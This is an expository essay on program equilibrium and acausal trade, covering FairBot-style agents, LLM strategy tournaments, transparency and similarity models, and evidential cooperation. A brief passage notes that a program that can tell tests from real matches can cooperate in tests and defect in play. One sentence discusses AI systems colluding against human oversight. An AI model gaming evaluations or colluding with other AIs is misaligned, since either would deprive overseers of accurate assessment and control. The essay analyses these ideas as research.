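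All three types generally did best when paired with the cooperative type. The other two exploited it, but only moderately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from match to match and settled on variants of tit for tat. They analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, relying instead on how the opponent had played. Much of the cooperation therefore came from repeated play, as in 2014, so it is weak evidence about what would happen in a single match.

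Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a type's share of the population grows when that type earns more than average. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the initial mix of types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the initial mix.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a language model reads the opponent's current program, writes the best reply it can find, and improves it over several attempts. Whether this leads to cooperation depends on the opponent's program. The best reply to CooperateBot is to defect, whereas the best reply to FairBot is any program that provably cooperates with it.

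A model might also treat its opponent differently if it believes the opponent is a copy of itself. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested this with a repeated public goods game, in which each player decides how many tokens to put into a shared pot. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves, which was not always true. Contributions differed measurably between the two conditions. This shows that a model's belief about who it is playing can affect how much it gives, but because the game is repeated, its contributions may also depend on how it expects the others to respond in later rounds.

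### Strategies written in plain language

In Glass, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English instead of code, and a language model reads both players' documents and decides what the first player does. The motivating example is first contact between two civilisations in space. One will probably be far more advanced, able to do as it likes and to study how the weaker one makes decisions.

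One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. Each pair of strategies plays twice, once in each role. A player's payoff from v units is ln(1 + v), so the first units are worth more than later ones. The payoffs from the two games together form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Other shares | Other takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player shares** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **Player takes** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

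A dictator who shares gives up 0.68, and the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much. With the standard payoffs, the other player gains only twice what a cooperator gives up, so this game is more favourable to cooperation.

The nine strategies played one another and themselves, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge:

| Strategy | When it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
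| Cooperation coalition | The recipient is cooperative, but not so generous that it supports takers | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient follows a norm of reciprocity | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would cooperate with each other | 55.62 |
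| Intelligence | The recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

Selfish did worst because only Generous shared with it. Seven of Glass's nine strategies respond to their opponents, and all seven take from Selfish. In 2013, by contrast, a program that nearly always defected did best. Glass's scores depend heavily on which strategies were included, and no rival entrants were trying to fool the judge.

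Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same 81 decisions and agreed with the first judge on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. The disagreements were about borderline questions, such as whether Anti-exploiter is generous enough to count as supporting takers.

The judge also settles what happens when two Mirrors meet, since both sharing and both taking are consistent with their rule. In the same situation, two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, and two grounded FairBots cooperate because each has a small chance of cooperating without looking. Mirror has no such mechanism, so two Mirrors share because the judge picks that outcome. Glass acknowledges that this is a property of the judge and not of the strategy. The judge acts as a cooperative oracle, and both players have to use one that prefers the better outcome.

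Glass also suggests that models that defect against an opponent whose strategy they can't read would cooperate conditionally if they could read it. The tournament doesn't test this, because the model only applies other people's rules as a judge and has no payoff of its own.

### Evolution among programs that read each other

Duclaux and colleagues studied a population of eight programs, using outcomes they had proved for every pair. In two pairings the outcome depends on the open problem about proof length, so they assumed one answer and later tried the other. Each program scores 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited.

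The eight include CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. A fifth, TitForTatBot, cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. The other three come from the 2013 tournament:

- DBot defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
- OBot cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot cooperates if its opponent would defect against DefectBot and would also cooperate with either CooperateBot or EBot.

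The equilibria fall into three separate groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. Every equilibrium in this group requires each player to choose DupocBot at least one time in nine, and DupocBot is the only program they all require. In the third, both players always defect and get 0 each.

The second group contains a single symmetric equilibrium without DupocBot. Each player chooses CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate when two CooperateBots meet, when CooperateBot meets OBot, or when two EBots meet. The probability of mutual cooperation is 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/36 = 11/18, and each player's average payoff is 1.5.

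Duclaux and colleagues then applied replicator dynamics to find which equilibrium a population would reach. Every run from a random starting mix ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was sometimes the only survivor, but more often it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Three other sets of programs, each larger or smaller than the original eight, had the same three groups of equilibria. Every population reached full cooperation in two of these sets, and 97.5% did in the third. With the other answer to the proof-length problem, 95.9% of populations of the original eight programs reached full cooperation.

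A population that starts as a random mix of these programs almost never ends up in mutual defection, which is one worry about program games because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. But the random mixes contain every program, including a fair number of DupocBots. A population that starts with almost all defectors would be a harder test.

### Can conditional cooperation last?

A commenter on the 2013 LessWrong announcement of FairBot's theory raised a different objection, that a population of FairBots might reach cooperation and then lose it. A CooperateBot among FairBots gets the same payoff as everyone else, so nothing stops random mutations from turning more and more FairBots into CooperateBots. Once there are enough CooperateBots, DefectBots can invade, and the commenter concluded that the population would end in mutual defection. A population of CliqueBots would not drift in this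 way, because CliqueBots punish any mutant immediately.

With the standard payoffs, a lone DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, while the residents get 2, so it does better than they do once CooperateBots make up more than half the population. The replicator runs don't test this risk of invasion, because replicator dynamics has no mutations. When DupocBots and CooperateBots earn the same, their shares don't change.

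Defection does not have to win, though. As DefectBots spread, CooperateBots do worse than FairBots, because a CooperateBot gets 0 against a DefectBot and a FairBot gets 1. DefectBots earn more than FairBots only while CooperateBots outnumber FairBots. Once enough CooperateBots have disappeared, FairBots start to earn more than DefectBots, and under replicator dynamics the population returns to cooperation. In a small population, however, chance might eliminate the last FairBots first, and defection would then take over as the commenter expected.

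One way to prevent the drift is to punish unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does. But the commenter pointed out that PrudentBots cooperate with FairBots, so they could drift into FairBots first. Glass's Cooperation coalition takes from anyone who shares with takers, which leaves Generous with a lower payoff even when Selfish has died out. But Chivalry defends Generous by taking from the coalition, so two strategies that both reward cooperators and punish takers end up punishing each other.

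Glass modelled authors who choose strategies with higher expected scores more often, and started the model from 2,000 random mixes. About 80% of these ended with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator in equal shares, and almost no Generous. The other 20% ended with a population that included both Chivalry and Generous. Nearly everyone shares in both outcomes, so which of the two norms prevails makes almost no difference to total welfare. The second outcome is stable only if the recipient gains more than four times what the dictator loses by sharing. At a ratio of two, as in the standard payoffs, only the first kind of outcome remains.

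### Learning between transparent agents

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, observed a similar drift in learning agents. Each agent can predict how its opponent will play against it, and four probabilities describe its behaviour:

1. how often it predicts its opponent before acting;
2. how often it cooperates when it acts without predicting;
3. how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation;
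4. how often it cooperates after predicting defection.

Two agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, adjust their probabilities slightly, and play again. An agent scores 40 for exploiting a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 10 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. At least one time in 1,000, each agent must act without predicting the other, which stops the chain of predictions. One possible agent is Grounded FairBot.

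A naive learner changes its probabilities in whatever direction would raise its own payoff if the opponent stayed the same. Two naive learners end up always defecting, even though programs that would sustain cooperation are available to them. Only the naive learners fail to reach cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner summarise the paper as showing that transparent learners in general fail to do so.

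Hutter also tested learners that take account of how their own changes will affect the opponent's next adjustment, such as LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). A LOLA learner can discover that rewarding cooperation will teach its opponent to cooperate. When two LOLA learners each expected the other's adjustments to be about three times their real size, they almost always reached mutual cooperation within 1,000 steps, with an average payoff of 29.8 out of 30. Learners that expected very small adjustments behaved like naive learners and defected.

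Hutter then started two naive learners close to grounded FairBot. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps. An imperfect grounded FairBot occasionally defects by accident, and an opponent that predicts this defection may copy it, which can set off more defections. Against such a program, an agent does slightly better by cooperating without predicting anything, so both learners began to predict less often. Each then had less reason to reward the other's cooperation and gradually rewarded it less.

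In the commenter's scenario, drift towards unconditional cooperation happens by chance, because CooperateBots and FairBots earn the same. Here, a small but steady incentive pushed the learners towards it. Two LOLA learners with the same starting point kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps, because each took into account that becoming too generous would teach the other to defect. They still became more forgiving than grounded FairBot, and sometimes cooperated after predicting a defection.

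The same methods did much worse in Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve. Hutter's payoffs are the same as before, except that each driver gets −30 if both go straight. When two naive learners play, one ends up always swerving and the other always going straight. A learner that looks further ahead can push its opponent into swerving by committing to go straight whatever it predicts, but both learners may try this at once. With the simplified formulas from the papers that introduced these methods, learners that expected large adjustments each counted on the other to give way, and both often ended up going straight.

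## How much agents must know about each other

Most of the programs described so far read their opponent's complete code, and those that search for proofs usually work in the same system of arithmetic. Researchers have loosened both assumptions. Agents can still cooperate with much less shared knowledge, but how much they need depends heavily on how they use it.

### Transparency maps

Someone who deals with an AI model may be able to question it without seeing its code, or may know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues represent such partial knowledge with a *transparency map*, a rule that determines what belief a program receives about its opponent's program. The players, Row and Column, choose from a fixed list of programs. Row's program receives a probability for each program on the list, such as 70% for DupocBot and 30% for DefectBot, rather than Column's code. These probabilities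 depend on which program Column chose.

If the map always assigns probability 1 to Column's actual program, the game is the ordinary program game. If it assigns the same probabilities whichever program Column chooses, Row learns nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every map, because DefectBot defects whatever belief it receives.

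### Changes the other player cannot see

A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always switch to a program that takes whichever action it likes and gives the other player exactly the same belief as before. Suppose both players can do this. Then the program game's equilibria, leaving aside those in which players choose their programs at random, lead only to Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

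1. Take any such equilibrium, and let a be Row's action and b be Column's.
2. Let x be Row's best reply to b in the original game. Row can switch to a program that plays x and looks the same to Column.
3. Column's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays b.
4. Row now gets the payoff of x against b. Switching cannot help in an equilibrium, so a was already as good a reply to b as x.
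5. The same argument applies to Column, so a and b are best replies to each other.

Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma knows the other's program only from a set of tests, and a program can tell a test from a real match. It can then cooperate in every test and defect in the match, which leaves only mutual defection.

The theorem applies only if, for each program, there is another that produces the same belief but acts differently. When every program produces a different belief, players can in principle detect any switch from one program to another. Whether they cooperate then depends on how their programs respond to the beliefs.

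### A sharp threshold

Duclaux and colleagues tested this with the eight programs and the payoffs from their evolutionary simulations. Each program computes what its original rule would do against every program on the list, then adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a set threshold, called its caution.

The maps give higher probabilities to programs that resemble the actual opponent. One set of maps measures resemblance in behaviour by counting the listed opponents against which two programs act differently. The other measures resemblance in code by counting the edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

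Suppose a map compares programs by their behaviour, and each additional difference cuts a program's probability to a third of what it was. When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, the map assigns about 72% to DupocBot, 8% each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, and 4% to the other four programs together. DupocBot would cooperate with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities add up to 80.2%. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9.

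Duclaux and colleagues compare maps by their transparency, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a map removes. They measure this by how much a single program, drawn at random using the probabilities in the belief, reveals on average about the actual opponent. Eight equally likely programs represent 3 bits of uncertainty, or three yes-or-no questions. A map with a transparency of 0.48 removes 1.44 of those bits, leaving about as much uncertainty as three equally likely candidates.

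With a caution of 0.8 and maps that compare behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation also becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Other levels of caution have similar thresholds:

| Caution | Transparency needed, comparing behaviour | Transparency needed, comparing code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
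| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a caution of 1, a program cooperates only when it is certain, so full cooperation requires full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of the behavioural maps, where they cycle and cooperate about 20% of the time.

The exact numbers depend on the set-up. Duclaux and colleagues tried other lists of programs only under full transparency, so nobody knows how far the thresholds would move with them. The results also assume one answer to the unsolved question about proof length. With the other answer, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency. But at the higher levels of caution it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

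A more basic limitation is that these programs make poor use of their information. The belief always assigns the highest probability to the opponent's actual program, because no other candidate matches it as closely. A program that assumed it was facing the most likely candidate would therefore identify its opponent correctly at any transparency above zero. The thresholds show how much transparency these cautious programs need, which may be far more than cooperation requires.

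Duclaux and colleagues suggest that limiting what AI systems know about each other could make it harder for them to collude against human oversight.

### Knowing only how similar the other player is

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) reduces what agents know about each other to a single number, which measures how different their policies are. Each player submits a policy that takes this number as input and chooses an action. The number might come from a mediator, or from evidence that both policies came from the same code base.

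In the simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold, and the player cooperates if the difference it observes is no higher than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error, drawn separately for each player and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both players always cooperate.

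Suppose Row lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it can sometimes defect. The gap is now 0.1, so Row cooperates only if its error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. Column cooperates if its error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. With the standard payoffs, Row gets 1 − 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 = 2, the same as before. Row neither gains nor loses from the change, so the original thresholds are only a weak equilibrium. If cooperating gave the other player 3 instead of 2, lowering the threshold would make Row worse off.

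Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, and so is mutual defection. If the error follows a bell curve, then with the standard payoffs, both players use the same threshold in every equilibrium, and it is no higher than the curve's peak. Each player then cooperates at most half the time and gets a payoff of at most 1.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues' main theorem is that a single number measuring the difference between the players' policies can support every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, where programs read each other's full code. For each outcome, they use a measure that is 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 if either submits anything else. The policies play the target outcome at 0 and punish at 1, which makes the outcome an equilibrium. This resembles CliqueBot, except that the measure checks for the right policy instead of the program, so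 the theorem shows little about what an ordinary measure of similarity could achieve.

A more natural measure of similarity also narrows the choice of equilibria. Suppose that the measure treats both players alike, that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does, and that players can look very different whatever they intend to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and other symmetric games where the effects of the players' actions add up, any Pareto-optimal equilibrium must then give both players the same payoff. Otherwise, the player with the lower payoff could gain by copying the other's policy. With full access to source code, many equilibria with unequal payoffs are possible.

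### Learning to use similarity

Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks to play a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. One complex function represents full cooperation and another represents full defection. A network cooperates more the closer its outputs are to those of the cooperative function. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The networks observe the average difference between their outputs, plus a random error, and take turns learning to respond to each other.

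Players that started from random networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. Cooperating with similar opponents benefits a player only if those opponents do the same, and a random network is very unlikely to do so by chance.

The researchers then prepared each network by training it to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect as the difference grew. After the preparation, the networks cooperated almost fully, but they quickly unlearned part of this when they started to train against each other. They still reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of 28 runs, and the average payoff over all runs was −2.77. The experiment shows that learning can preserve some similarity-based cooperation, but the networks got the basic idea from the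 preparation. The preparation also taught them to tell copies from random opponents, which might not help them against a skilled defector.

Language models can respond to similarity without such training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% but never at 100%.

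Their equilibrium concept roughly fits the six models. It assumes that if one player switches actions, the other makes the same switch with probability b. With the standard payoffs, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gets 3 − 2b on average instead of 2, and one who abandons mutual defection gets 2b instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium if b is above one half, but in the model of translucent players, mutual defection is always an equilibrium too.

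Scores had much the same effect whether they were based on moral dilemmas, personality tests or exam questions. Only two of the five models in this part of the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, largely ignored scores based on coin tosses or die rolls, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that a score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence of how the other player will act, and that otherwise it may just be a persuasive label.

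### Revealing secrets on conditions

Players may also have private information about the game itself. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), two countries are close to war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, which a strong country 2 rejects.

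A strong country 2 could prevent the war by letting inspectors verify its strength. But the inspectors would also discover which of two sites is its weak point, and country 1 could then make a profitable sneak attack. Without an inspection, country 1 would have to guess the site, and the risk of guessing wrong makes a sneak attack unattractive. Country 2 therefore refuses inspection and the countries fight, although both would prefer a suitable division of the territory.

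DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets each player make disclosure conditional on the other's commitments. Country 2 would admit inspectors only if country 1 had committed to an agreed division and to not attacking the weak point. They prove a folk theorem for such commitments. The possible equilibrium payoffs are the feasible ones that give each player at least what the others could hold it to if they shared their private information with each other but not with that player. An earlier folk theorem by Françoise Forges, which had no verified disclosure, also required that no player could gain by lying about its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem doesn't need this condition because players can withhold information but cannot fake it.

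The devices in the proof recognise each other by identity, as CliqueBot does, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a version of grounded FairBot that checks whether the other programs disclose their information and keep to the agreement. The programs share a source of randomness, so that when one cooperates without checking, they all do. An opponent can exploit this slightly, gaining at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game if ε is 0.01.

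An agent that shows an opponent its source code may reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or putting copies of both agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't. Each player would still need evidence that the code it sees is the code that will run. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that the players' commitments may be incompatible.

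### FairBots with different logics

Players who can read each other's code may still reason by different rules. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots with different proof systems still cooperate if both systems contain a common core strong enough for the argument by Löb's theorem. The core must also be able to prove how the two FairBots work and that both systems contain it.

The systems can even contradict each other. Suppose Row uses PA+1, which has the axiom that PA is consistent, while Column uses PA with the added axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. Column's axiom is false if PA is consistent, but it doesn't lead to a contradiction, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA is the common core. Let A be the statement that Row cooperates and B the statement that Column cooperates:

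1. PA proves that A holds if Row's system proves B, and that B holds if Column's system proves A. This is how the two FairBots work.
2. PA also proves that both systems contain PA. So if PA proves "A and B", Row's system proves B and Column's system proves A.
3. PA therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable in PA, then A and B hold.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both systems contain that proof, so both FairBots find what they need and cooperate.

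A common core does not make both players safe. Column can be exploited by an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. Column's system proves that this opponent cooperates, so Column cooperates, but the opponent defects. Column lacks FairBot's usual protection because Column's system isn't sound.

Cooperation fails if one agent's proof system is too weak. Suppose Column's system has the ordinary rules of logic but no axioms about numbers or programs. It can prove that Row either cooperates or doesn't, but not which, so Column finds no proof and defects. If Row's system is sound, it cannot prove that Column cooperates, so Row defects too and each gets 1.

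Barasz and colleagues present the common core as sufficient, and a small change to this example shows that it isn't necessary. If Column's system has the extra axiom that Row cooperates with Column, Column proves this at once and cooperates. Row's system can verify that short search, so it proves that Column cooperates, and Row cooperates too, which makes the axiom true. But Column's programmer had to know about Row in advance, just as someone who gives a CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents has to know about them.

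## What the models assume that acausal trade lacks

Column's programmer knew that Row existed, but agents who have never been in contact may not know even that about each other. Some of the people who built these models are also cautious about applying them to real agents. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer, "In a word, no, not yet." They describe two features of their set-up as artificial, the perfectly reliable exchange of source code and the very long computations that even the bounded programs might need. They see only a slight analogy with human beings, who can't read each other nearly so well. They think governments and corporations may be closer to the programs, but that the results don't apply straightforwardly to them either. They claim to have shown that a better approach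 to decision theory is possible, but not that it is practical.

An argument from the models to acausal trade needs at least six premises:

1. Each agent's choice is linked to what the other predicts.
2. Each agent's prediction is about the other agent as it actually is.
3. Both know which game they are playing.
4. The other agent exists.
5. One outcome stands out, so both aim for the same one.
6. Both can afford the computation.

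In a program game, the organiser satisfies the first four assumptions by announcing the payoffs and giving each program the other's code. The last two are a problem even in this setting.

### How a choice can be linked to a prediction

Suppose Column has submitted FairBot, and Row's programmer cares only about what their choice will cause. DefectBot would earn 1 and FairBot would earn 2, so the programmer submits FairBot. This doesn't require any unusual theory of rationality, because the organiser sends Row's text to Column's computer, and Column's program cooperates in response to what it reads.

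Row cannot affect an agent with whom it has no contact. Column may have an excellent model of Row, but Row's choice did not help cause that model. A causal reasoner therefore treats Column's action as fixed and gains 1 by defecting. Treutlein proves a general version of this for agents in separate parts of a large universe. If each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each part, then in any Nash equilibrium every agent pursues only its own goals in its own part.

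Armstrong (2017) explains in *Acausal trade*, a series of posts, that it doesn't help a causal reasoner to turn itself into a cooperator beforehand, because a distant agent will never learn of the change. A causal reasoner who expects to face Newcomb's problem does have a reason to become someone who takes only the opaque box, but only for predictors who will learn of the change before they predict.

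Critch's two programs cooperated in separate rooms although neither one's output caused the other's, but each had already received the other's code. If agents haven't received each other's code, the link between their choices has to be evidential or logical. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* defends evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that people should cooperate with similar agents elsewhere in a large universe. According to the FAQ, the link could come from evidential decision theory, superrationality or functional decision theory. Under functional decision theory, it depends on whether the two choices are logically connected, as the outputs of two copies of the same program are.

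The logical link is the closest to the program models, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that nobody has said how to calculate with it. An agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't, and functional decision theory doesn't specify what else would then be true. The FAQ concedes that the theory has no clear formalisation, so it is uncertain how the link extends from exact copies to near-copies, and acausal traders would rarely be exact copies.

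Defenders also argue that causal reasoning fails on its own terms. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe two scenarios in which a causal reasoner voluntarily loses money. The FAQ adds a bet from the philosopher Arif Ahmed about a sentence on a slip of paper:

| | The sentence is true | The sentence is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
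| **Bet 2** | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The sentence says that the past was in a state that would cause the person to take Bet 2. The past is fixed and Bet 1 is better either way, so a causal reasoner apparently takes Bet 1. But anyone who takes Bet 1 can be confident that the sentence is false, and loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 can expect to win $1. One commenter replies that a causal reasoner can take Bet 2, since taking it makes the sentence true. The commenter is treating the sentence as a claim about the choice, but it is a claim about the past, which causal decision theorists usually say we cannot influence.

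Even if these arguments succeed, they don't show how strongly the choices of two distant agents are linked. Treutlein assumes this dependence and lists its nature among the open problems.

### Knowing the other agent and the game

A commenter on LaVictoire's announcement of the FairBot paper expected it to have few practical uses, because people rarely have reliable access to a stranger's source code. The commenter wrote that most real cooperation involves kinship, repetition or reputation.

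Some later models need less than the full code, such as a belief about the opponent's program or a similarity score, but this information still depends on the actual opponent. If a player can change its action without changing what the other believes, program games have only the ordinary Nash outcomes. A distant agent's action never causally affects what the other believes, so cooperation is possible only if an agent that was going to act differently would also have been predicted differently.

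Glass replaces code with a plain description, on the grounds that anything known about a person, an organisation or an AI comes from observing, analysing and summarising it. A reader can then recognise a cooperative strategy however its author words it, but may also misread it. A cooperator loses much more by being mistaken for an exploiter than by sharing, so authors have a strong incentive to make their strategies easy to read. Glass's dictators read the other side's real document, whereas acausal traders would have to write that document themselves.

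The forum question *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?* gives the sceptic's case against trade between two agents who only model each other. If the agents can't check on each other, neither seems to have a reason to think the other is similar enough to cooperate with. If they can, calling the trade "acausal" is misleading.

Treutlein's model, written in 2018 and revised in 2023, falls between the two, because its agents need only a probability distribution over what others are like. Each player is a civilisation in its own part of the universe, with a *type* that specifies its values and abilities. All players start with the same probabilities for how types are distributed. Each learns its own type and updates on it to estimate what the others want and can offer.

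The model therefore drops the assumption that players know each other's values and options. It still assumes that they know how many civilisations there are and have the same prior probabilities, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Treutlein calls these assumptions unrealistic, at least for humans, and is unsure how much of the cooperation would remain without them. Similarly, FairBots with different logics can disagree about many things, but to cooperate they need a common core for reasoning about each other.

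### A partner who may not exist

Suppose Row uses evidential reasoning and its possible partner exists with probability e. If the partner exists, it cooperates with probability p when Row cooperates, and defects with probability q when Row defects. With the standard payoffs, Row starts from 1, pays 1 to cooperate, and receives 2 if the partner exists and cooperates:

- Cooperating earns 1 − 1 + 2ep = 2ep on average.
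- Defecting earns 1 + 2e(1 − q) on average.

Row should therefore cooperate when 2e(p + q − 1) is greater than 1. If the partner's choice always matches Row's, p and q are both 1 and e must be above 50%, so no correlation is strong enough when e is 50% or less. If p and q are both 0.9, e must be above 62.5%. If they are both 0.75, Row should not cooperate, because it would gain nothing by doing so even if the partner certainly existed.

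This result depends on a fixed exchange, in which each side either gives up 1 unit of utility to give the other 2 or does nothing. Under that exchange, few people would trade with any particular alien, because few would give it a better than even chance of existing. Armstrong's agents can instead choose how much to help. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, raising it slightly further lowers the agent's own utility by x times that amount, so the first bit of help takes almost nothing from the helper. If both certainly exist, each raises the other's utility by 1 and loses 1/2, for a net gain of 1/2.

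If each agent thinks the other exists with probability r, *Acausal trade* has each agent help until the loss from helping a little more reaches r. Each then gives r, loses r²/2 by doing so, and expects r × r in return, for an expected gain of r²/2. Some trade is worthwhile at any probability above zero, but the gain shrinks quickly, from 1/2 at certainty to 1/8 when r is 1/2 and 0.005 when r is 0.1. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease" because each agent is less likely to receive help and would receive less of it.

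Treutlein finds that the gain shrinks faster or slower depending on how quickly returns to resources diminish. The table shows how much two types of agent with different values each gain from trade, compared with pursuing only their own values. Each type thinks that others are more likely to share its own values. In the logarithmic case, each agent has a billion units of resources.

| Chance that another agent is of the other type | Gain if utility is the square root of resources | Gain if utility is logarithmic |
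|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With logarithmic returns, an agent that already has a great deal loses little by giving some away, and a small share is worth a lot to the recipient.

Compromise also becomes more attractive as the number of agents grows. In another of Treutlein's examples, an agent can create 3 units of utility for everyone who shares its values and nothing for the other type, or compromise and create 2 for everyone. Other agents are equally likely to be of either type. Suppose all the agents make the same choice. With only one other agent, compromising yields 2 + 2 = 4 on average, while selfishness yields 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. With ten others, compromising yields 22 and selfishness 18, because the agent's own contribution is now small compared with everyone else's.

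In a very large population, compromise benefits an agent in this example only if more than a third of the others are of the other type, because its payoff rises by 2 for each agent of the other type that compromises and falls by 1 for each of its own type that does. The agents therefore have to reason alike but want different things. These requirements can conflict. Suppose half of the others are of each type, and an agent believes that everyone with its own values reasons as it does, but that only 40% of the other type do. It then expects to lose 0.5 per agent and gain only 0.4, so it shouldn't compromise. If it had the same doubts about both types, the expected gains and losses would shrink in the same proportion, and it should still compromise if the population was large enough.

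Defenders of ECL claim that the universe is large, perhaps infinite, so similar agents very probably exist somewhere. The question is then how common they are. Treutlein considers an infinite universe the most likely setting for ECL, but his model allows only finitely many agents. It also assumes that there are far fewer types than agents. If nearly every agent had its own values, each type might be too rare to be worth helping.

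Agents could also avoid the double decrease by honouring the deal they would have struck before anyone knew who would exist. In this thought experiment, disembodied souls negotiate before the universe begins, with each one's utility weighted by its chance of existing. Two agents with equal chances would then help each other as much as if both were certain to exist.

Armstrong thinks that trading with agents who don't exist is like selling insurance against non-existence to agents who already exist. An agent that expects a bet on a coin can commit itself before the coin lands, but no agent can commit itself before it exists. Once it exists, it has nothing to gain from those who don't. Someone who learned that they might have been born with radically different values, which they consider stupid, would have no self-interested reason to start serving those values. Armstrong allows exceptions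 if an agent suspects that it is a simulation taking part in the negotiation, or if a large network of agents enforces the deal. The worlds in which the other agents exist might also be real, but then this is ordinary acausal trade.

### Choosing the same compromise

Most of the models allow many possible deals, and correlated reasoning doesn't narrow them down. Treutlein extends Spohn's result on dependency equilibria to agents who are uncertain about each other, showing that any outcome every type prefers to acting alone is still an equilibrium. A cooperative oracle would rule out outcomes that leave possible gains unrealized, but both sides would have to consult the same oracle.

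Treutlein proves that if payoffs add up across places and the agents' options vary smoothly, the agents can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. An example that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong shows why. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets 1 from each unit that either of them spends on her. Bob gets √(2s) from s units that one of them spends on him, so his returns diminish. If both are selfish, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

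Now suppose both want to compromise but use different weights. Alice counts a point of Bob's utility as equal to a point of hers, and Bob counts it as three of hers. Alice then spends 0.5 units on Bob, and he spends 4.5 on himself. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 4. If both had counted a point of Bob's as two of Alice's, each would have spent 2 units on Bob. He would still have got 4, but Alice would have got 11.

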